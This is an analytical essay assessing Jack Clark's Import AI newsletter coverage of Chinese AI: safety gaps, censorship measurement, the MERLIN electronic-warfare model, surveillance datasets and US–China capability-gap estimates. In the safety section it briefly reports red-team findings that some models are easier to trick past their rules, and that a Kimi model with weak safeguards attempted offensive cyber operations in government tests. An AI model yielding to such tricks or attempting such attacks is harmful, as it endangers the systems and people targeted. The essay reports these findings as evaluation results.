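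Clark concluded that the study was mostly "proof that Moonshot made a very good model", and noted that the model's safety problems were milder than DeepSeek's. He also wrote that the alignment scores showed "a very real east-west divide", but the comparison is too narrow to support that claim. It included only two American models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and these companies may be unusual. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a report on a visit to the country, most of the safety gap between American and Chinese models disappears when those two companies are left out. One source for this is a Concordia AI website that plots safety against capability for 47 models. Adam Gleave of the American safety group FAR.AI also found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to trick into breaking their rules, followed by Google's and xAI's, and then Chinese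 models. Some difference between American and Chinese models therefore remains, but much of the divide seems to separate OpenAI and Anthropic from all other developers.

Clark had a conflict of interest, because people in his own company's fellowship programme helped compare a rival's model with Claude, and Claude came out safer. He listed the programme among the affiliations but did not discuss the conflict. Gleave's ranking makes it unlikely that the conflict alone explains the result. The British and American government bodies UK AISI and CAISI also reported that the next Kimi model had weak safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in their tests.

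### Censorship

Clark's treatment of censorship has become more careful. In January 2024 he guessed that DeepSeek's safety data contained Party preferences, and in 2025 he noticed that the Shanghai lab had not tested for them. He then reported measurements from the Kimi study, which found that Kimi K2.5 refused questions on sensitive Chinese political topics more often than the American models did, but less often than DeepSeek V3.2.

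Clark cautioned that he had not seen the reverse test, in which Chinese and American models answer questions that are sensitive in the West. Without it, he wrote, it was hard to tell "cultural fluency" from actual repression. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) has since compared models' political biases on American and Chinese issues in two languages, which is close to the test he wanted.

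Counting refusals also ignores the content of the answers a model does give. The China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 named none and described the Chinese government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also promoted government initiatives. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, GLM-4.5 replied that there was no such process. A simple count could score all four responses as answers, although three of them gave the government's position instead of the information requested. Three models and a couple of questions are too few to measure how common this is, but they show that a proper test would have to check what the answers contain.

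It also matters where the censorship happens. In July 2024, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* described a way to find out. The testers put the same political questions to the downloadable versions of four Chinese models and, for three of them, to the versions the regulator had approved for use in China. If only the approved version avoids a question, the cause is probably a filter or extra training for the Chinese market, and a foreign company running the downloaded model may never encounter the censorship. If both versions avoid the question, the avoidance is in the model itself.

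### Electronic warfare

Clark's most explicitly military item on China, headlined "China builds a dataset and AI model for electronic warfare", is about MERLIN, a language model that can read radio signals. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 450* that some of the researchers behind the model had links to the Chinese military.

The paper supports him. Shen, She and colleagues (2026) propose in *MERLIN* that such models could help devise ways to jam hostile signals or resist an enemy's jamming. One of them works at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, and another at China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. Their interest is not unusual. Chen reported in *'New form of war'*, a South China Morning Post article, that Chinese industry experts argued AI would produce smarter radar and communications that confuse enemy jammers.

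In MERLIN, an encoder turns a signal into numbers, a small network translates these into a form that a language model can use, and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answers questions about the signal. The researchers trained the whole system on questions and answers, then made two copies. One stayed fixed and received clean signals, while the other received noisy versions of the same signals and learned to match the first copy's internal representations and answers. This is supposed to help when the noise is stronger than the signal, which is common during jamming.

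On multiple-choice questions about signals, MERLIN averaged 78.3%, against 32.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 23.2% for GPT-5. The general models were at a disadvantage because they received each signal as a long string of numbers in text. A small Qwen model scored 72.9%, and the researchers don't explain in their discussion of the results how it did so much better than GPT-5. The special training on pairs of clean and noisy signals raised accuracy on noisy signals only slightly, to 65.1%, from 62.9% with ordinary further training.

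Clark made two small errors. He gave the dataset's size as 100,000 examples instead of about 134,000, probably because the researchers use the older name EM-100K in one caption. He also wrote that MERLIN won on all the reasoning tasks, but the small Qwen model narrowly beat it on one of the four, countering radar jamming. A more serious problem with these tasks is that the researchers scored each proposed strategy by how much of its wording matched a reference answer, so a high score doesn't mean that the strategy would work.

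There are other reasons to doubt that MERLIN is close to use in combat. More than 98% of the signals in the researchers' data pool were simulated, and each signal lasts about 51 millionths of a second. Clark acknowledged that secrecy made it hard to compare MERLIN with armies' existing systems, but still predicted that AI would dominate this kind of warfare. His narrower point, that a team can now achieve a lot with a good dataset and an existing language model, has better support, because Shen and colleagues did all their training on one server with eight graphics processors.

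The subject alone would not have shown that the work was military. In November 2026, *LEMMO* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Zhejiang University, presented a similar kind of model as a tool for understanding signals in general. The model can process recordings of up to eight million samples, while MERLIN's signals have 1,024.

### Crowds and ships

Clark went further beyond his source in issue 419, where he described Fudan University's CrowdTrack under the line "Turnkey authoritarianism via AI". The dataset has 33 videos of people in everyday places, with more than 700,000 annotations that follow over 5,000 individual paths. Some of the footage comes from building sites, where uniforms and helmets make workers look alike, so a tracking system has to rely on gait and body shape.

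In "Why this matters", Clark argued that mass surveillance used to be expensive and that AI is making it cheap. That is a reasonable argument about the technology, and research of this kind does contribute to it. But *CrowdTrack* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents its work as a contribution to a classic problem in computer vision, and calls pedestrian tracking the most popular branch of that field. The only sentence Clark quoted on possible uses was about captioning and similar tasks. "Turnkey" is also the wrong word for a benchmark built around cases that existing systems find difficult. Clark himself wrote that AI still had trouble following several people through fast-moving crowds.

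Chinese security forces want related tools. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studies the Chinese military's published requests to suppliers, which include systems that recognise people by their faces or gait. CSET suggests that the military is looking for commercial vendors outside the traditional defence industry. This makes it more plausible that civilian research could reach the military, but it does not connect CrowdTrack to any buyer.

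The same distinction applies to WUTDet, a collection of 100,576 images containing 381,378 ships. Researchers from three Chinese universities gathered it over three months from a boat near the port city of Zhoushan, in fog, glare and rain as well as good weather. *WUTDet* (2026) compares 20 ship-detection systems and introduces a separate test of how well such systems handle images from other datasets. Clark expected a wide range of harmless uses, such as identifying boats in civilian ports, but mentioned the sea and air drones in Ukraine and wrote that "one must assume it will have other uses as well". His only evidence for this was that weapons also need to recognise ships.

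Seven months later Clark was more sceptical about a dataset with a more obvious military use. A2A-UAV, from universities in Nanjing and Hong Kong, has 105,263 samples for training drones to spot other drones in flight. The researchers collected them in a playground, a park and a garden, using commercial drones as targets. In issue 482, he suspected that such datasets were "pretty irrelevant to militaries" compared with what armies might be collecting in Ukraine, though he said he was speculating. If he is right, that weakens his earlier reading of WUTDet too, since a navy can photograph ships from its own vessels.

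## Did the coverage improve Western understanding, and how accurate was it?

Clark wrote about DeepSeek a year before most of the West had heard of it. His estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models have been fairly close to those of outside testers, though he sometimes rated Chinese models more highly than they did. It is much harder to show that his coverage changed what people believed.

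### A year's notice

Clark first covered DeepSeek on 15 January 2024, in an issue whose title began "China's good LLM". On 27 January 2025, the day he published his item on R1, the chipmaker Nvidia fell 18% and lost $589 billion in market value, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Regular readers had therefore known for a year that DeepSeek existed and was good.

Clark was not the only analyst who followed DeepSeek early. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute and its DigiChina project, that "keen analysts" had followed the company's early development and that AI scientists around the world knew some of its methods, while the broader American discussion missed it.

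His early notice was also less specific than it looks in hindsight. In the January 2024 item, he did not identify DeepSeek as a future rival to OpenAI or mention costs. Costs probably did much to frighten investors a year later, when DeepSeek's new models seemed to match OpenAI's at a small fraction of the price. Even a careful reader of the item might not have expected the crash.

### How far behind?

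Clark put Kimi K2 "a few months behind the US frontier" in July 2025. Several groups have measured the gap more formally.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has used it to compare American and Chinese models released since 2023. It has separately compared open-weight and closed models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute made its own estimate, which NDTV reported. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, toured China's leading laboratories and later gave a rough figure in his newsletter, Interconnects, after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

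| Source | What it compared | Period | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| AI Security Institute, via NDTV | Chinese open-weight models and the closed frontier | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AI Security Institute, via NDTV | The same, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | About 8 |
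| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | From January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | Chinese and American, or open and closed, models | July 2026 | 3 to 5, down from a "debated" 6 to 9 |

If "a few" means three or four, Clark's phrase understated the lag for 2025 as a whole but was about right by the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's scores suggest that it was also reasonable in the month he wrote it. In late July 2025, a Qwen model scored 145.3, just above the 144.9 of OpenAI's o4-mini, which had come out in April. Chinese scores then stalled. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking got 145.1 in November and DeepSeek V3.2 got 144.6 in December, while OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 150 in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November. The lag grew from three or four months to seven or eight, though the exact number of months is uncertain because the scores have margins of error of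 several points.

A gap measured in months shrinks when a strong Chinese model appears and grows until the next one. Clark's estimate described the gap at one point in time and would have been more useful with a range.

The gap suddenly shrank again in July 2026 with the release of Kimi K3. The evaluator Arena rated it above the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the result and described how American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China lagged by six to twelve months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had toppled the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, as reported in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Readers who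 had accepted Clark's estimate of "a few months" had less to correct. However, Arena's result covered only front-end coding, and UK AISI and CAISI found K3 significantly worse than the best American models at cyberattacks.

### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two whose questions are not public, so developers could not easily have trained on them.

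| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 97 | 92 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44 | 60 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46 | 63 |

To turn such scores into months, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI found the values that best fit all the results, giving each of five fields equal weight, and checked when American models had reached the same ability.

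On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so Opus had about three times V4 Pro's odds and GPT-5.5 about twelve times. These gaps are large given that V4 Pro nearly tied with Opus on the public science questions.

The gap can be even wider in real use. According to 4o4 AI's summary of his predictions, Lambert thinks closed models are "more robust and generally useful" than open models with similar scores. In a piece about coding agents such as Claude Code, carried by PodRocket, he suggested that an equivalent open model might take 12 months or more to arrive. This is plausible because agents doing real work have to handle vague instructions and recover from their own mistakes, whereas benchmark questions are usually well defined.

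But a laboratory that is eight months behind on difficult tasks can still supply the model that many developers choose. Meinhardt and colleagues argued that users liked DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because the models were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

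Clark's verdict on Kimi K2 relied on Moonshot's own scores. Meinhardt and colleagues warned that many leading models perform differently under independent testing, and this applies to American models too. Clark links to his sources, which lets readers check his reporting, but the links usually lead to the developer's own numbers. They don't show how a model does on tests its developer left out.

### "Perhaps a bit overblown"

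In 2025 Clark called the excitement about DeepSeek "perhaps a bit overblown" during a panel at the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings together lawmakers and technology executives (Benzinga, *Jeff Bezos‑Backed Anthropic Co‑Founder Says DeepSeek Hype Is 'Overblown'*). He said DeepSeek's model looked "six to eight months behind" American frontier systems and that a shortage of computing power was its main handicap.

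This is hard to reconcile fully with the R1 item, where he questioned the Western lead because R1 broadly matched OpenAI's o1. Part of the difference is that OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, before R1 came out, so R1 could match o1 and still be behind OpenAI's best work. The panel remark also did not contradict most of the R1 item, which was about how quickly reasoning ability would spread, but his emphasis had clearly changed.

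Clark's panel estimate, in which he talked down a competitor, was more accurate than his praise of it at the opening of the R1 item. The estimate almost exactly matches Epoch AI's average of seven months, whereas the R1 opening made the American lead sound smaller than it was.

### Readers and influence

The 70,000 to 100,000 weekly readers claimed in Clark's biographies are evidence of reach, but they don't show what anyone learned.

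At least some AI policy researchers read Import AI, and one study challenged a claim in it. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a study of 26 large Chinese models for the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a March 2021 issue as an example of the common view that Chinese laboratories do not discuss ethics. In that issue, Clark noted that a paper did not discuss bias or ethics and called this typical of Chinese research organisations. Ding and Xiao found that 12 of the 26 projects did discuss ethics or governance, including bias, misuse and environmental harm.

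Clark's remark was more accurate than the citation makes it seem. Fourteen of the 26 projects included no discussion of these issues, and the examples that Ding and Xiao describe in detail all date from October 2021 or later. He may well have been right in March 2021, but his generalisation was out of date by the time they published.

The programmer Simon Willison has passed on Clark's comments about Chinese models to his own readers in two of the 12 blog posts he has tagged with Clark's name. In one, he relayed Clark's comment that Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5-Coder on about 23 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for Meta's LLaMA 3. In the other, posted the day after the R1 item, he quoted Clark on the 800,000 samples that could turn other models into reasoning models. Willison also wrote that Clark's "excellent long-running newsletter" led him to take Clark more seriously than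 many other sources. He doesn't say, though, that he first heard of either laboratory from Clark.

Clark has also spoken to policymakers directly. In 2024 he appeared on a panel moderated by Senator Cory Booker. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Implications of AI on the Global Balance of Power*, the speakers argued that papers from Tsinghua University were as impressive as those from American universities. A year later he testified before the House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Even if a lawmaker changed their mind about Chinese AI because of Clark, it would be hard to tell whether the newsletter contributed.

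Western understanding remained patchy. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) wrote in September that very intelligent people around the AI industry kept telling him "I'm not a China expert, but…" before defending American strategy with claims about China. Such people are likely readers of Import AI. They might have known even less without it, but nobody has made that comparison. The evidence so far shows that Import AI has reach and the trust of some readers, but it doesn't show that the newsletter changed Western beliefs about China.

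### Clark's stake in a competitor

The newsletter's description of its author names Clark as a co-founder of Anthropic, but individual items do not always repeat this. In issue 480, Clark reported that a startup had used a non-public Anthropic model to prove an important conjecture in quantum computing, and headed his interpretation "we are in the singularity". He did not mention there that he had co-founded Anthropic.

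The obvious defence against the suspicion that Jack Clark writes to protect Anthropic's sales is that he praises the company's rivals. He called Kimi K2 the best open-weight model in the world, and when he misjudged DeepSeek's strength, he tended to overstate it.

But Anthropic also has political interests. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, Clark (2025) told the House committee in June 2025 that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, and that it also had to get safety right. The race seems more urgent when China is close, so praise for Chinese models could help Anthropic in Washington even if it did not help the company with customers. Such praise is therefore weak evidence of independence.

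The outside measurements are better evidence. Clark's estimates of general ability fall within or near their range, so a large bias in either direction is unlikely. His safety comparisons deserve more caution, because Anthropic markets itself partly on safety and fewer outsiders have measured the difference.

### What Chinese sources add

In 2022 Clark covered a long position paper, which he read as a sign of Chinese intentions. It appears to be *A Roadmap for Big Model*, which has 200 pages and nearly 100 authors. More than ten of its sections contained plagiarised material, according to Ding and Xiao, who cite the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had given the writing to graduate students, with as little as a week for a section. A paper written that way is poor evidence of anybody's strategy, but a reader who relies on English papers can miss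 how it was written. The scandal broke in April 2022, possibly too late for Clark to include it.

Ding and Xiao also used Chinese sources to correct English-language coverage that had called WuDao 2.0, the 1.75-trillion-parameter system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the largest language model ever trained. WuDao 2.0 was a series of separate models, and no paper clearly described one with that many parameters.

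Several newsletters regularly do this kind of work, providing information that a summary of a technical paper can't. ChinAI publishes translations, AI Safety in China follows official statements and domestic safety research, and Recode China AI covers the companies. Meinhardt and colleagues linked to Recode China AI's article on a model from the entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee that closely resembled Llama. After R1, ChinaTalk collected reactions from the Chinese press, executives and social media. One headline was about Chinese AI dominating the foreign media, so some of the excitement in China was about the excitement abroad. ChinaTalk also interviewed the investor Kevin Xu about how DeepSeek manages its staff and how fame might affect its relations with the state.

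These sources can also challenge Clark's interpretations. He has presented Zhipu's coding agent and a benchmark for Huawei chips as steps towards recursive self-improvement. In a ChinaTalk essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge more slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world. But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies take self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, which supports Clark's reading.

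Relying on English sources is less of a handicap when judging the models themselves. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes engineers in China who built their models with Claude Code, although Anthropic's service is blocked there. One researcher said his lab relied on Western evaluators such as Artificial Analysis, SemiAnalysis and Lambert's Interconnects to judge new models.
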